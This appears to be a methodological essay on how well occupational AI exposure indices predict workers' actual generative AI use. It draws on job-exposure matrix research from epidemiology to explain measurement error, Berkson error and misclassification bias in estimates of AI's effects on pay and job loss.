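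The combined score predicts adoption much less well than Felten's index does alone, which is odd because that index is one of its components and agrees closely with the others. The difference probably comes from the adoption figures. Bick and colleagues pooled four waves, left out occupations with few respondents and gave large occupations more weight. Adoption was also lower in 2024, and a single year's survey spread over 333 occupations would leave very few respondents in many of them. Ogut and Yin call their correlation moderate and treat it as support for their score, but it illustrates at least as well how noisy adoption rates can be when a survey divides its sample so finely.

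Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, used a representative survey of employees in Germany, linked to data on the workers and their workplaces. Exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in AI use between occupations. They argue that exposure captures only whether AI can do a task, while employers and workers also care whether using it is worthwhile. For example, if a payroll clerk is highly productive for her wage and the software is expensive, it may not be worth using the software even if it could do her work.

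They turned this idea into an index by estimating how productive workers are at each task relative to their pay, converting exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity, and inferring the cost of using AI for each task from where people actually use it. Their index explained almost 60% of the variation between occupations, and it differed substantially from the exposure-only approach for about 30% of workers.

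Some of the rise from 14% to 60% is probably due to fitting, because the costs are estimated from the same adoption data that the index is then used to explain. A fairer test would be to estimate the costs in one year or country and predict adoption in another. The 14% does not have this problem, and it is far below the 40% to 53% that the better scores reach in the United States. Part of that gap may be because the German survey dates from 2024, when generative AI was newer.

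### Where the scores miss

To find the occupations where exposure and adoption diverge most, Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line relating adoption to zeta and compared each occupation's actual adoption rate with the rate on the line. The "predicted" rates are therefore the best linear fit to adoption rates already observed, not forecasts made in 2023.

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
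|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 61.0% | 34.4% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36.0% | 75.7% |
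| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

Receptionists and chief executives have nearly the same predicted adoption rate, but chief executives are about ten times as likely to use generative AI. Medical secretaries, customer service representatives and claims clerks all have a predicted adoption rate of 61.0%, so they must have the same zeta, but their actual rates range from 17% to 34%.

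Some of the misses are probably due to chance. If an occupation has only 20 respondents and about half of them use AI, the margin of error is roughly 22 percentage points either way. The largest misses among hundreds of occupations will also tend to be ones that chance made larger. It is hard to believe that three in five construction equipment operators use generative AI for their jobs, and an online panel may have reached unusual ones. The clerical misses are more credible because they are in the same direction for several similar occupations.

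Bick and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A worker uses AI for a task if the gain is larger than the cost of adopting it, and the cost has three parts. One belongs to the task, such as a rule against pasting confidential records into a chatbot. One belongs to the worker, such as a lack of computer skills. The third covers whatever is peculiar to that worker on that task. In symbols, worker *i* adopts AI for task *t* when

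*g*ₜ > *μ*ₜ + *ξ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ

where *g* is the gain and the terms on the right are the costs to do with the task, the worker and the combination of the two.

Suppose AI would raise two payroll clerks' output on a task by 30%, but confidentiality rules impose a burden equivalent to 10 points of that gain. The first clerk already knows how to use a chatbot, so her own burden is only 5 points. Her total is 15, which is less than the gain, so she adopts AI. The second clerk would have to learn from scratch, which adds 25 points. His total is 35, so he does not adopt it. An exposure score describes only the potential gain, which is the same for both clerks.

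The researchers suggest that both kinds of cost are high for clerical workers. Medical secretaries and claims clerks handle private data under strict rules, follow standard procedures and may have little to gain personally from working faster. Chief executives and computer specialists have more freedom in how they work. The survey did not measure these costs, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

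The clerical gap may also arise because workers can report only the AI they know they are using. A customer service representative whose software suggests replies, or a receptionist whose booking system sorts messages with an LLM, may well say they don't use AI. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound. If embedded AI is more common in clerical software than in other tools, the survey would understate adoption more for clerical workers than for others, and the exposure scores would be less wrong than they look. A worker's own use may also be the wrong standard if the aim is to study job losses.

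### Workers in the same occupation

An index could rank occupations perfectly and still poorly predict whether an individual worker uses generative AI, because workers in the same occupation often differ. In about 40% of occupations, between 20% and 50% of workers use it, and only about one occupation in six has an adoption rate above 70%. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow".

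Occupation and survey wave together explained 17.6% of the variation in whether individual workers use generative AI. Predicting from these amounts to giving each worker the true adoption rate of their occupation, so 17.6% is roughly the most that any index with one value per occupation could explain in these data. Zeta explained 8.1% and Felten's index 8.6%, about half of that maximum.

Because the outcome is a yes or a no, these low percentages can reflect large differences between occupations. Suppose 60 of 100 market analysts use AI and 30 of 100 payroll clerks do. That difference would matter to anyone planning a training programme, but occupation explains only 9% of the variation among the 200 workers. Occupation is also a poor guide to any one worker. Guessing "yes" for every analyst and "no" for every clerk would be wrong for 70 of them, compared with 90 for guessing "no" every time.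 With overall adoption near 45%, the 17.6% in the survey implies that occupations typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points.

A more detailed matrix, with a value for each task instead of each occupation, would not solve the problem. Across 332 categories of work activity, zeta explained 44% of the variation in adoption rates, beta 34% and alpha 7%, each similar to or slightly below the result for occupations. Zeta explained 2.8% of the variation in individual workers' use of AI on individual tasks. Which task a worker was doing explained 10.7%, slightly less than the worker's occupation, which explained 11.1%. That difference is surprising if adoption depends mainly on what AI can do, and it suggests that people who use AI for one part of a job carry it over to other parts.

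The researchers tested this with 55,634 combinations of worker and task, limited to people who do at least two tasks:

| What the prediction uses | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Task | 11.2% |
| Task, plus age, sex, race and education | 12.7% |
| Task, plus the identity of the individual worker | 44.0% |

Knowing who the worker is improves the prediction far more than knowing the task. Part of this gain is nearly automatic, because more than half of workers don't use generative AI at all and so answer no for every task. But it also reflects a real finding, that the main divide among workers is whether they use AI at all, and the task matters less.

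### Who adopts

The 44% could reflect workers' employers as well as their personalities. Each worker has one employer, at least in the main job, so a company-wide ban or free subscription affects all of a worker's tasks, and this analysis cannot distinguish it from a personal trait. Bick and colleagues list the work environment among the possible causes, alongside skills, beliefs and willingness to experiment, but their survey cannot separate most of these.

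Among current users doing the same number of tasks in the same occupation, those who were already using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks. Early adopters may simply be keener on AI, so the researchers also looked for differences in use that did not stem from a worker's own enthusiasm. For each task, they predicted the worker's use of AI on his or her other tasks from how often other people use it for those tasks. A rise of 10 percentage points in this predicted share went with a rise of 5 to 7 percentage points in the chance of using AI for the given task. Workers whose jobs involved tasks that others often do with AI were also more likely to use it at home.

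These results support the idea that people learn to use AI in one setting and then apply it elsewhere, but only if people with tasks suited to AI were not already more inclined to use it than others in their broad occupational group. This assumption is easier to accept when comparing workers within detailed occupations, but in that comparison the estimate fell to 1.3 points and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers call this estimate unreliable because tasks varied too little among workers in the same detailed occupation.

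If learning does matter, adoption within occupations should deepen as people gain experience. The 17.6% ceiling could then rise if nearly everyone in exposed occupations eventually uses AI, or fall if use becomes common in all kinds of work. Validating an exposure index against use in 2026 would therefore not establish how well it predicts use in 2028.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, uses a survey with a stronger sampling method. Interviewers met about 36,600 randomly selected workers in 35 European countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. Only 12% used generative AI for their job, and the share ranged across countries from under 3% to about a quarter. Exposure strongly predicted adoption, but the relationship was steeper for workers with a university-level education, those whose jobs involved more analysis and problem-solving, and those with more say in decisions at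 work. It was also steeper in countries where more people regularly used computers and where employers provided more training. Workplace size made no clear difference.

The same exposure score thus corresponds to different amounts of actual use in different countries. The Nordic team gave each country its own version of FINJEM to allow for such differences. Users of AI exposure indices often apply US scores to workers elsewhere without adjusting them. This might be acceptable for ranking occupations by potential, but not for estimating how many people in Romania or Portugal work with AI.

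Henseke also found that women used generative AI less than men, mainly in the most exposed occupations. He cites a Danish study of 11 exposed occupations in which women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, even among colleagues in the same workplace with the same mix of tasks. These gaps are consistent with the American result that age, sex, race and education explain very little. A 16-point difference between men and women matters for fairness and for any study that compares their wages, but it leaves most of the variation among individuals unexplained, just as a 30-point gap between analysts and clerks explains only 9% of the variation among those workers.

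### How much workers with the same job differ in other exposures

Workers in the same job differ in their exposure to chemicals as well as to AI. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Within- and Between-Worker Components of Occupational Exposure*, Kromhout, Symanski and Rappaport (1993) assembled about 20,000 measurements of chemical exposure, mostly from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Every worker had worn a sampling device, or pads on the wrists for chemicals that reach the skin, on at least two occasions. The repeated measurements let the researchers separate lasting differences between workers from day-to-day changes in one worker's exposure. After excluding small groups and doubtful data, they had 1,574 workers in 165 groups, each of people with the same job title in the same factory.

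Kromhout and colleagues counted a group as fairly uniformly exposed if 95% of its workers had average exposures within a twofold range. Only 42 of the 165 groups (25%) met this criterion. The range was more than tenfold in almost 30% of groups and more than fiftyfold in 10%. Hygienists had generally assumed that such groups were uniformly exposed.

The method treats the logarithm of a worker's exposure on a given day as the sum of the group's average, the worker's lasting deviation from that average and a deviation for that day. The ratio between the top and bottom of the range that covers 95% of workers is then exp(3.92 × *S*), where *S* is the standard deviation of the workers' lasting deviations. In the median group, *S* was about 0.36, which gives a ratio of about 4. The same calculation for a single worker's exposure on different days gives a ratio of about 15.

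The day-to-day figure is a reason for caution with surveys that ask how many hours people used AI last week, because researchers can separate habitual use from the events of one week only by asking the same people again. The yes-or-no question that Bick and colleagues used is less vulnerable to this problem, since most people know whether they use AI for their job at all.

The groups in this study were also much narrower than those in an AI exposure index, which does not distinguish between employers. Finer groups would probably help with AI, because some employers encourage its use and others forbid it, but the chemical data suggest that large differences between workers would remain. Recorded features of the workplace did not explain these differences well either. Whether work was indoors and whether the production process was continuous explained 41% of the variation in how much exposure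 fluctuated from day to day, but the best model of the differences between workers explained only 13%.

### Comparing a matrix with workers' own reports

Epidemiologists also test whether a matrix leads to the same conclusions about health as information collected from each worker. *Validation of JEM Soignances Job-Exposure Matrix Through Comparison with Self-Reported Exposures* (Singier, Fadel and colleagues, 2025) does this for 12,219 French healthcare workers. JEM Soignances gives the share of workers in each healthcare occupation who are exposed to factors such as night work, heavy lifting and stress. These shares are averages of workers' own answers, much as they would be in an AI matrix built from the adoption rates that Bick and colleagues have published.

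The researchers used the shares to label each worker exposed or unexposed, then estimated how exposure related to health problems, once with the matrix and once with each worker's own answers. Agreement between the two varied by kind of exposure. For working hours and schedules, 10 of 16 associations with sleep problems and depressive symptoms were similar in direction and size. For physical strain and pain, the ranges of uncertainty overlapped in 11 of 15. Where the results differed, the matrix usually gave the weaker association.

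The matrix did badly on effort-reward imbalance, in which a job demands more than it gives back in pay, security or esteem. Workers who reported a severe imbalance had 3.18 times the odds of depressive symptoms, but the odds ratio was only 1.37 when the matrix was used instead of workers' own reports. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a quarter of the association. A more detailed matrix, which also took account of the establishment's size and whether it was public or private, showed no association (odds ratio 0.99).

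This was a favourable test, since the matrix was built from the answers of workers in the same cohort as those in the comparison. A matrix can do well when the job largely determines exposure, as it does for nurses on night shifts. It does much worse when two nurses on the same ward can differ as much as a nurse and a pharmacist. Generative AI use seems closer to the second case, since more than four fifths of the variation in the American figures lies within occupations. A table of adoption rates would correct the errors for receptionists and chief executives as groups, but not for individuals within those groups.

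Some of the gap between 3.18 and 1.37 may be differential error in the self-reports, because the same people reported both their working conditions and their symptoms, and someone who is depressed may judge a job more harshly. Whether someone uses a chatbot is easier to report accurately than whether a job is fair, but the same caution would apply to a survey that asked people about both their use of AI and whether it had made their work better or worse.

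## What happens to an estimate when every worker gets the occupation's average?

A study can estimate the effect of AI correctly using an occupation's adoption rate, even though the rate is a poor guide to any one worker in that occupation. This depends mainly on how accurate the rate is and whether the effect of exposure is linear.

### Errors in each worker's own exposure

Suppose that each weekly hour of AI use raises hourly pay by the same amount, *β*. Then

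*Y* = *α* + *βX* + *e*

where *Y* is a worker's pay, *X* is her true weekly hours of AI use, *α* is the average pay of people who never use AI, and *e* is everything else that affects pay. If *e* is unrelated to *X*, a researcher can recover *β* by dividing the covariance of pay and hours, which measures how far the two move together, by the variance of hours, which measures how much workers differ.

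A survey records *X* + *u*, where *u* is the error in a worker's answer. Classical error is unrelated to both true hours and pay, so it leaves the covariance unchanged. However, it adds to the variance in the denominator:

estimated slope = *β* × var(*X*) / (var(*X*) + var(*u*))

If true hours have a variance of 16 and the errors a variance of 4, the estimated slope is 16/20, or 0.8, times the true slope, so an effect of 10 cents is estimated as 8 cents. Surveying more people would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10 cents.

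The formula agrees well with a simulation in *Estimation methods with ordered exposure subject to measurement error and missingness* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2012). The simulation had five groups of 30 workers, and every worker's exposure was measured with error. In one setting, true exposure had a variance of 0.18 between groups and 0.6 within them, and the error had a variance of 0.5. The formula gives a loss of 39% (1 − 0.78/1.28), and the simulated estimates were off by about 40%.

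### A correct average

Now suppose the researcher doesn't know individual workers' hours but has the correct average for each occupation, *Z*. A worker's true hours are *X* = *Z* + *b*, where *b* is her departure from the average. Using *Z* in place of *X* produces Berkson error. Because the departures average zero within every occupation, they are uncorrelated with *Z*, and the covariance of pay with *Z* is *β* × var(*Z*). Dividing by var(*Z*) gives the regression slope, which is *β*, with no shrinkage.

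The three payroll clerks from the earlier example use AI for zero, three and twelve hours, and the researcher assigns each of them five. If every hour adds 10 cents to hourly pay, their gains are 0, 30 and 120 cents. The average gain is 50 cents, which is what five hours would add. The assigned hours are wrong for every clerk, but their average is correct, and the slope depends only on the group averages.

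Giving every worker the occupation's average makes the estimate less precise. Workers' departures from the average add noise to the outcome, and the assigned values vary much less than true exposure does. The American survey figures allow a rough calculation of the loss. If 45% of workers use AI, the variance of the yes-or-no answer is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Occupation accounts for 17.6% of this, so the variance between occupations, *B*, is about 0.044, and the variance within them, *W*, is about 0.204. A researcher who has only occupation averages therefore needs about 5.7 times as many workers for the same precision. A study of 50,000 workers would be about as precise as one of 8,800 that recorded each worker's own AI use.

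These numbers are illustrative. The 45% is for May 2026, whereas the 17.6% comes from four pooled waves and includes small differences between them. The calculation also ignores anything else that workers in an occupation have in common. For example, a fall in demand for payroll services would hurt all payroll clerks at once, making the true loss of precision greater.

Hygienists have long accepted this loss because the alternative, measuring each worker, was usually worse. *Individual-based and group-based occupational exposure assessment* (1998) put together equations for both strategies and applied them to a decade of industry-wide exposure surveys. Measuring each worker gave precise slopes that were biased toward zero, substantially so in most scenarios. Group averages gave less precise slopes with almost no bias. The paper recommended choosing between the strategies on validity rather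 than precision.

In chemical measurements by Kromhout and colleagues, a worker's exposure varied far more from day to day than average exposure differed between coworkers. These measurements suggest that, on a logarithmic scale, the slope within a typical group would shrink to about a fifth of its true value if a study took one day's sample from each worker.

This argument for averages is weaker for AI, because workers' reports of whether they use it are more reliable than a single air sample. Economists use occupation averages mainly because their data contain no other measure of exposure.

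### Averages estimated from a few workers

In practice nobody knows an occupation's true average. Someone has estimated it from a sample, and by chance the sample may contain too many AI users or too few. If *k* workers per occupation answered the survey, this adds an error with variance *W*/*k* to the assigned value. This is the shared part of a matrix's error, and because it is classical, the slope shrinks as before:

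estimated slope = *β* × *B* / (*B* + *W*/*k*)

With the values of *B* and *W* above, the shrinkage depends on the number of respondents as follows:

| Respondents per occupation (*k*) | Share of the true slope that remains |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

With the minimum of 20 respondents that Bick and colleagues set, the shrinkage is about a fifth for the smallest occupations in their comparison and less for the others. Their data can also be used to check the formula, because the fraction left after shrinkage should equal the correlation between occupations' adoption rates in two separate surveys, as long as the true rates don't change. Their correlations between waves are 0.80 to 0.84, which match the formula's results for 19 to 25 respondents per occupation. Those numbers of respondents are plausible given their minimum of ten in each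 wave.

The formula applies when the people surveyed about AI are not the people whose pay is under study. If they were the same people, a chance surplus of AI users would show up in their pay too, and the estimate would not shrink as long as their answers were accurate. The estimate does shrink when a matrix is built from one survey and applied to another.

*Bias in the estimation of exposure effects* (2011) introduced the term "quasi-Berkson" for the error in an estimated average. In true Berkson error, a worker's departure from the assigned value is unrelated to that value, but the two are related when the average comes from a small sample. If the sample of payroll clerks happens to include too many AI users, the assigned rate is too high, and the other clerks will tend to fall below it. The paper found that slopes shrank less when samples were large (*k* in the formula), workers within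 a group were alike (*W*) and groups were far apart (*B*).

When Kim and colleagues simulated measuring only ten workers in each group, with slightly larger errors than before, the estimate based on group averages was off by 20%. They reduced this to 3% by using the known order of the groups. This correction also suits occupations when experts are confident about the ranking.

Van Tongeren, Kromhout and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment of the sensitivity of the relation between current exposure*, tested equations of this kind using measurements of dust exposure and lung function for individual workers in the European carbon black industry. They estimated the relationship between exposure and lung function from the individual data, and again after grouping workers by job, by job and factory, or into five exposure groups that they formed afterwards. They then compared the results with the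 equations' predictions.

The equations ranked the grouping schemes in roughly the right order, but the slopes differed from one another by more than predicted. For the fine dust that reaches deep into the lungs, the actual standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the slopes, were two to three times as large as predicted. The equations also predicted that every scheme would show a statistically significant link between dust and lung capacity, the total amount of air a person can breathe out, but only the scheme with five exposure groups did. Van Tongeren and colleagues considered the equations useful because they performed this well even though the data violated most of the equations' assumptions. The results support using such formulas to choose between ways of grouping occupations, but give less support for relying on them for the exact size of the shrinkage or the uncertainty.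 The figure of 5.7 above may well be too low.

### Scores that are not averages

The derivations apply most directly to a matrix of adoption rates. An index such as beta or zeta is on a different scale, so the slope measures the effect of an extra unit of score. Its relation to the effect of using AI depends on how the score is related to adoption.

Zeta accounts for about half of the variation in adoption rates between occupations, but this does not show whether using it would bias a slope. If zeta, converted to the same scale, equals the true adoption rate plus random mistakes by the raters, the error is classical and the slope shrinks by half. If the true rates instead scatter around the values that zeta predicts, for reasons unrelated to pay, the error is Berkson error and the slope is unbiased. The correlation with adoption is the same in both cases. A researcher can tell them apart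 only with data on adoption, which would also let her rescale the score.

### Outcomes that are yes or no

Many studies of AI and work ask whether people lost their jobs. In these studies, researchers usually know each person's outcome but only the proportion of each group that was exposed. *Model specification and unmeasured confounders in partially ecologic analyses* (2005) examines two sources of bias in this design, one of which is a wrongly specified model.

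An invented example shows how this can arise. Suppose that in every occupation 5% of workers who don't use AI lose their jobs, compared with 25% of those who do. An occupation with no users loses 5% of its workers, one with 20% users loses 9%, one with 60% loses 17%, and one where everybody uses AI loses 25%. Researchers often analyse such outcomes with logistic regression, which assumes that exposure multiplies the odds of the outcome by a constant factor. The true odds ratio between users and non-users is 6.3. A researcher who had only the adoption rates would get different answers depending on which occupations she compared:

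| Adoption rates compared | Estimated difference in risk | Estimated odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 20 points | 23.4 |
| 20% and 60% | 20 points | 6.2 |
| 60% and 100% | 20 points | 3.4 |

A linear model of the probability of job loss gives the correct 20-point difference every time, because an occupation's risk is a weighted average of the risks of its users and non-users. Logistic regression can overstate or understate the odds ratio. This bias would be modest in most of the American data, where over 80% of detailed occupations have adoption rates above 20% and few exceed 70%, but it could be serious in a country where AI use is still rare.

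When exposure is a quantity such as weekly hours, the logistic slope usually shrinks. Kim and colleagues give an approximation for exposures that follow a bell-shaped distribution and outcomes that are not rare:

estimated slope ≈ *β* / √(1 + *c*²*β*²*V*)

Here *V* is the variance of exposure among workers with the same assigned value, and *c* is a constant of about 0.59. Suppose hours of AI use have a standard deviation of five within an occupation, so *V* is 25. If each hour raises the odds of job loss by 11%, the slope shrinks by only 4%. If each hour raises them by 35%, it shrinks by 25%. The slope shrinks this way even if the averages are correct. Group-based assignment therefore shrinks weak effects much less than strong ones, which helps economists, since most of the AI effects they look for are probably small.

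The best value to assign also depends on how exposure is distributed within a job. Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated studies of magnetic fields and brain cancer, using the job histories of 813 Canadians, in *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* (2023). The arithmetic mean worked best when exposure followed a gamma distribution, a common skewed distribution, while their earlier research had favoured the geometric mean for another, the log-normal. No method gave accurate estimates when the analysis compared patients only with similar people, such as those of the same age and sex. AI exposure indices give one number per occupation and no information about the spread around it, so their users can't tell which distribution applies.

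### Time until an event

Researchers who know when people lost a job or fell ill often use the Cox model. It estimates how exposure multiplies the hazard, which is the rate at which the event happens among people who have not yet had it. Kim, Yasui and Burstyn found in *Attenuation in Risk Estimates in Logistic and Cox Proportional-Hazards Models* that assigning everyone in a group the group's average exposure generally shrinks estimates more in Cox models than in logistic regression.

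The effect of AI can appear to fade over time because the most exposed workers leave the occupation first. Suppose half of an occupation's workers use AI and lose their jobs at a rate of 30% a year, while the other half don't use it and lose theirs at 10%. In the first year the occupation loses 20% of its workers. After three years, only 32% of the remaining workers use AI, and the annual rate has fallen to about 16%. The matrix still gives everyone a value of 50%, so the estimated effect shrinks even though the effect on each individual has not changed.

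Hoffmann, Laurier and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies*, measured the bias in simulations based on 5,086 French uranium miners, whose exposure to radon gas raises their risk of lung cancer. For the earliest years experts had to reconstruct exposures, later the mines used measurements at work sites, and only from 1983 did miners wear their own devices. The researchers added different kinds of error to the exposure records, simulated deaths from lung cancer, and estimated the effect without any correction. They did this for the Cox model and for a model in which the hazard rises in a straight line with exposure. The table gives the bias in the estimated effect:

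| Type of error | Error common to | Cox model, small error | Cox model, large error | Straight-line model, large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkson | nobody | −10% | −38% | −7% |
| Berkson | workers in a group | −9% | −38% | −6% |
| Berkson | all years of one worker | −28% | −62% | −20% |
| Classical | nobody | −13% | −59% | −13% |
| Classical | workers in a group | −13% | −60% | −11% |
| Classical | all years of one worker | −34% | −81% | −39% |

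Even small, independent Berkson errors biased the Cox estimate by 10%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 10% of the simulated studies. The researchers still detected an effect in every simulation.

An error shared by all workers in a group harmed the estimate about as much as an independent one. Errors that recurred for the same worker every year did far more harm, because the study added up each miner's exposure over his career, and independent errors partly cancel in such a sum. Over ten years, yearly errors with a standard deviation of 1 produce a total error with a standard deviation of about 3.2 if they are independent, but 10 if the same error recurs every year. Hoffmann and colleagues describe how such errors can arise. Some miners probably took their breaks in off-limits areas full of radon, away from the strong draught of the ventilation system, and so received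 more than their group's average year after year.

Exposure scores for generative AI probably contain errors of the same kind, since some workers use it for most of their tasks and others for none, and these habits seem to last. The errors would matter most in a study that added up scores over several years, because they would accumulate.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that group assignment does not always produce Berkson error, that Berkson error does not always leave estimates unbiased, and that individual measurement is preferable. These conclusions seem to contradict the 1998 recommendation, but the two mostly concern different models. The 1998 equations were for a straight-line relationship, and in Hoffmann and colleagues' straight-line model, independent Berkson error caused a bias of only 3% to 7%. Their Cox simulations assumed a very strong effect, in which each 100 units of radon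 exposure multiplied the hazard by more than seven. The Cox bias should be smaller with the weaker effects likely for AI.

Their second set of simulations shows that measurement error can distort the shape of an estimated effect. They made the errors largest in the early years, when exposures were also highest, and included shared errors. The true relationship was a straight line on the Cox model's logarithmic scale, but the estimated slope was six to eight times as large at low exposures as at high ones. A standard criterion for comparing models selected the wrong one in at least 99% of simulations. An economist who finds that AI's effect levels off among the most exposed workers should therefore consider whether the highest scores are also the least accurate.

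### Workers in the wrong occupation

The calculations so far assume that the researcher knows each worker's occupation. Occupation codes can be too coarse, or simply wrong.

Coarse codes are often a minor problem. Ohlander, Peters and Kromhout (2025), in *A less detailed job axis in a quantitative job-exposure matrix*, built two versions of a silica matrix from the same 15,000 or so measurements, one with an older, more detailed international classification of occupations and one with its less detailed successor. The estimated increases in lung cancer risk were similar with both. Detail still has some value, since in an earlier test of reduced versions of SYN-JEM, leaving out the estimates for specific jobs gave the poorest fit to the data.

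The variance formula explains this pattern. Merging occupations moves some of the variation from *B* to *W*, which reduces precision but doesn't bias a linear slope if the merged average is correct. If merging halved *B* in the AI example, a study would need about 11 times as many workers as one with individual data, instead of 5.7. Merging also increases the number of survey respondents per group, which reduces the shrinkage of the slope, but only if the merged occupations are alike. If pairs of occupations with 20 respondents each were merged, about 0.80 of the slope would remain if *B* halved, compared with 0.81 before merging, and 0.89 would remain if *B* fell only to 0.040.

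Wrong occupation codes are more harmful. If a share *q* of workers have the right code and the others have codes picked at random, the slope shrinks to *q* times its true value. Coders' real mistakes do less damage than random ones, because a payroll clerk is more likely to be miscoded as a bookkeeper than as a roofer. Coding errors in the survey that supplies the adoption rates make the estimated slope too steep, because they pull the occupations' rates closer together. If 10% of survey respondents have random codes and the overall adoption rate is 45%, an occupation with 80% adoption appears to have 76.5% and one with 20% appears to have 22.5%. The two kinds of mistake can therefore partly cancel, but not reliably.

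In *Influence of errors in job codes on job exposure matrix-based exposure assessment*, Petersen, Flachs and colleagues (2020) compared the job codes in Danish registers with codes based on job titles workers gave in questionnaires between 1976 and 2004. The register had the right code for 96% of dentists and 92% of police officers, but for only 14% of buyers, 12% of receptionists and information clerks, 7% of advertising and public relations managers, and 6% of production clerks. Despite these errors, the two sets of codes usually led to similar estimates of exposure to wood dust, noise, lifting, standing and work with raised arms.

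The agreement on exposure is less reassuring for AI. If a register records a receptionist as another kind of office worker, her estimated exposure to wood dust is still zero, but her estimated use of AI could change a lot. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, adoption ranges from 8% among receptionists to 79% among market research analysts. The registers were least accurate for several office jobs, and AI scores are high for office jobs and differ most among them.

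Expert coders also disagree with one another. In *Artificial intelligence exceeds humans in epidemiological job coding*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2023) report agreement between experts of 0.59 to 0.76 for the broadest occupational groups but only 0.40 to 0.56 for the most detailed codes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their software, developed and tested on 812,522 job descriptions, agreed with expert codes at 0.57 to 0.78 on the detailed level. Because experts supplied the standard, this shows that the software reproduces their judgement more consistently than a second expert would, but not that the codes are right. The exposures assigned from the software's codes matched those from the experts' codes in 75% to 98% of cases, depending on the matrix. As in Denmark, the matrices covered physical hazards, not exposures that vary mainly between desk jobs.

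### Averages and individual claims

An occupation's average exposure can be unfair to individuals even when it is accurate and every worker is in the right occupation. Kromhout and Heederik (2026), in *Using job exposure matrices to estimate an individual's exposure for compensation?*, considered the use of a job-exposure matrix to decide whether a sick worker's exposure was high enough to qualify for compensation. They accept that group averages don't bias the relationship between exposure and disease, but an average underestimates the exposure of many individual workers, who may then fall short of the threshold.

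Researchers used more than 80,000 repeated measurements to estimate how much workers' average exposures vary within a job, both between companies and between colleagues. From this they calculated a bandwidth factor, the ratio of the exposure of a worker one standard deviation above the middle of the job's distribution to that of the worker in the middle. About one worker in six is above that point. For dust and other particles, the factor ranged from 1 to 4 across industries, with a median of 2.5. It was smaller for gases.

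The Dutch scheme for occupational diseases multiplies the matrix's average by a default factor of this kind. Suppose a claimant needs 10 milligram-years of exposure to qualify and the matrix gives 5 for his career. With a factor of 2.5, his estimate becomes 12.5 and he qualifies. The scheme will therefore also accept some people whose exposure was only average. Its designers accepted this deliberately, because the scheme requires only that work plausibly caused the disease.

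A fund that retrained workers whose jobs AI had changed would face the same difficulty if it judged claims by occupation. A multiplier could help if the fund measured exposure in hours and had records of individual use from many employers. Multiplying would make no sense if the fund measured adoption. About 17% of medical secretaries use generative AI at work, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives 42%, which is wrong for every secretary because each one either uses it or doesn't.

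## What happens when occupations are sorted into exposed and unexposed?

An occupation's adoption rate can give an unbiased estimate of AI's effect when researchers use it as a number, but many studies of AI and work use only a label. They rank occupations by exposure score, call the top fifth exposed, and compare its workers with everyone else or with several lower groups. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, for example, divide occupations into fifths. Such comparisons are easy to explain and don't require the effect to rise in a straight line with the score. However, the label counts everyone in the top fifth as exposed and everyone in the comparison group as unexposed, which misclassifies many workers in both.

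### Sensitivity, specificity and the observed odds ratio

Suppose that 45% of workers use generative AI at work, the American figure for May 2026, and that 70% of those in the top fifth of occupations do. The 70% is an assumption, and probably a generous one, since only about one detailed occupation in six has a higher rate. Out of 1,000 workers, the label then sorts people as follows:

| | Use AI | Don't use AI | Total |
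|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth ("exposed") | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| All others ("unexposed") | 310 | 490 | 800 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of truly exposed workers whom the label identifies, is 140/450, or 0.31. Specificity, the share of truly unexposed workers whom it leaves out, is 490/550, or 0.89. A label that picked a fifth of workers at random would have a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.80, so this one is only modestly better than chance. The "unexposed" group contains more than twice as many AI users as the "exposed" group.

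To see how this affects a study, assume that AI changes the prospects only of people who use it themselves, that using it doubles their odds of losing their job, and that job loss is rare. The first assumption matters because if employers cut jobs due to software that the affected workers never use, a worker's own use is the wrong definition of "truly exposed", and these figures do not measure the label's errors.

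Stewart and Correa-Villaseñor (1991), in *False Positive Exposure Errors and Low Exposure Prevalence in Community-Based Case-Control Studies*, set out the algebra for an exposure with two levels. Let *p*₀ be the true share of exposed people among those without the outcome, and *OR* the true odds ratio. The true share among those with the outcome is

*p*₁ = *OR* × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀ + *OR* × *p*₀)

The label catches some of the exposed people and wrongly includes some of the unexposed. The share of people it calls exposed is therefore

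*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

in each group, with *p*₀ giving *q*₀ and *p*₁ giving *q*₁. A study that relies on the label finds

observed odds ratio = [*q*₁ / (1 − *q*₁)] / [*q*₀ / (1 − *q*₀)]

This holds if the error is non-differential, meaning that sensitivity and specificity are the same for people who lost their jobs and people who kept them. In the AI example, *p*₀ is 0.45 and *p*₁ is 0.62. The label classifies 20% of the people who kept their jobs as exposed, and 23.4% of those who lost them. The odds of being labeled exposed are therefore 0.25 and 0.306, a ratio of 1.23, so a doubling of the odds appears as an increase of less than a quarter.

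A better index would help only up to a point, because nearly half the workforce uses AI and the label covers only a fifth. Even if every worker in the top fifth used AI, the label would include only 200 of the 450 users, and the observed odds ratio would be 1.52.

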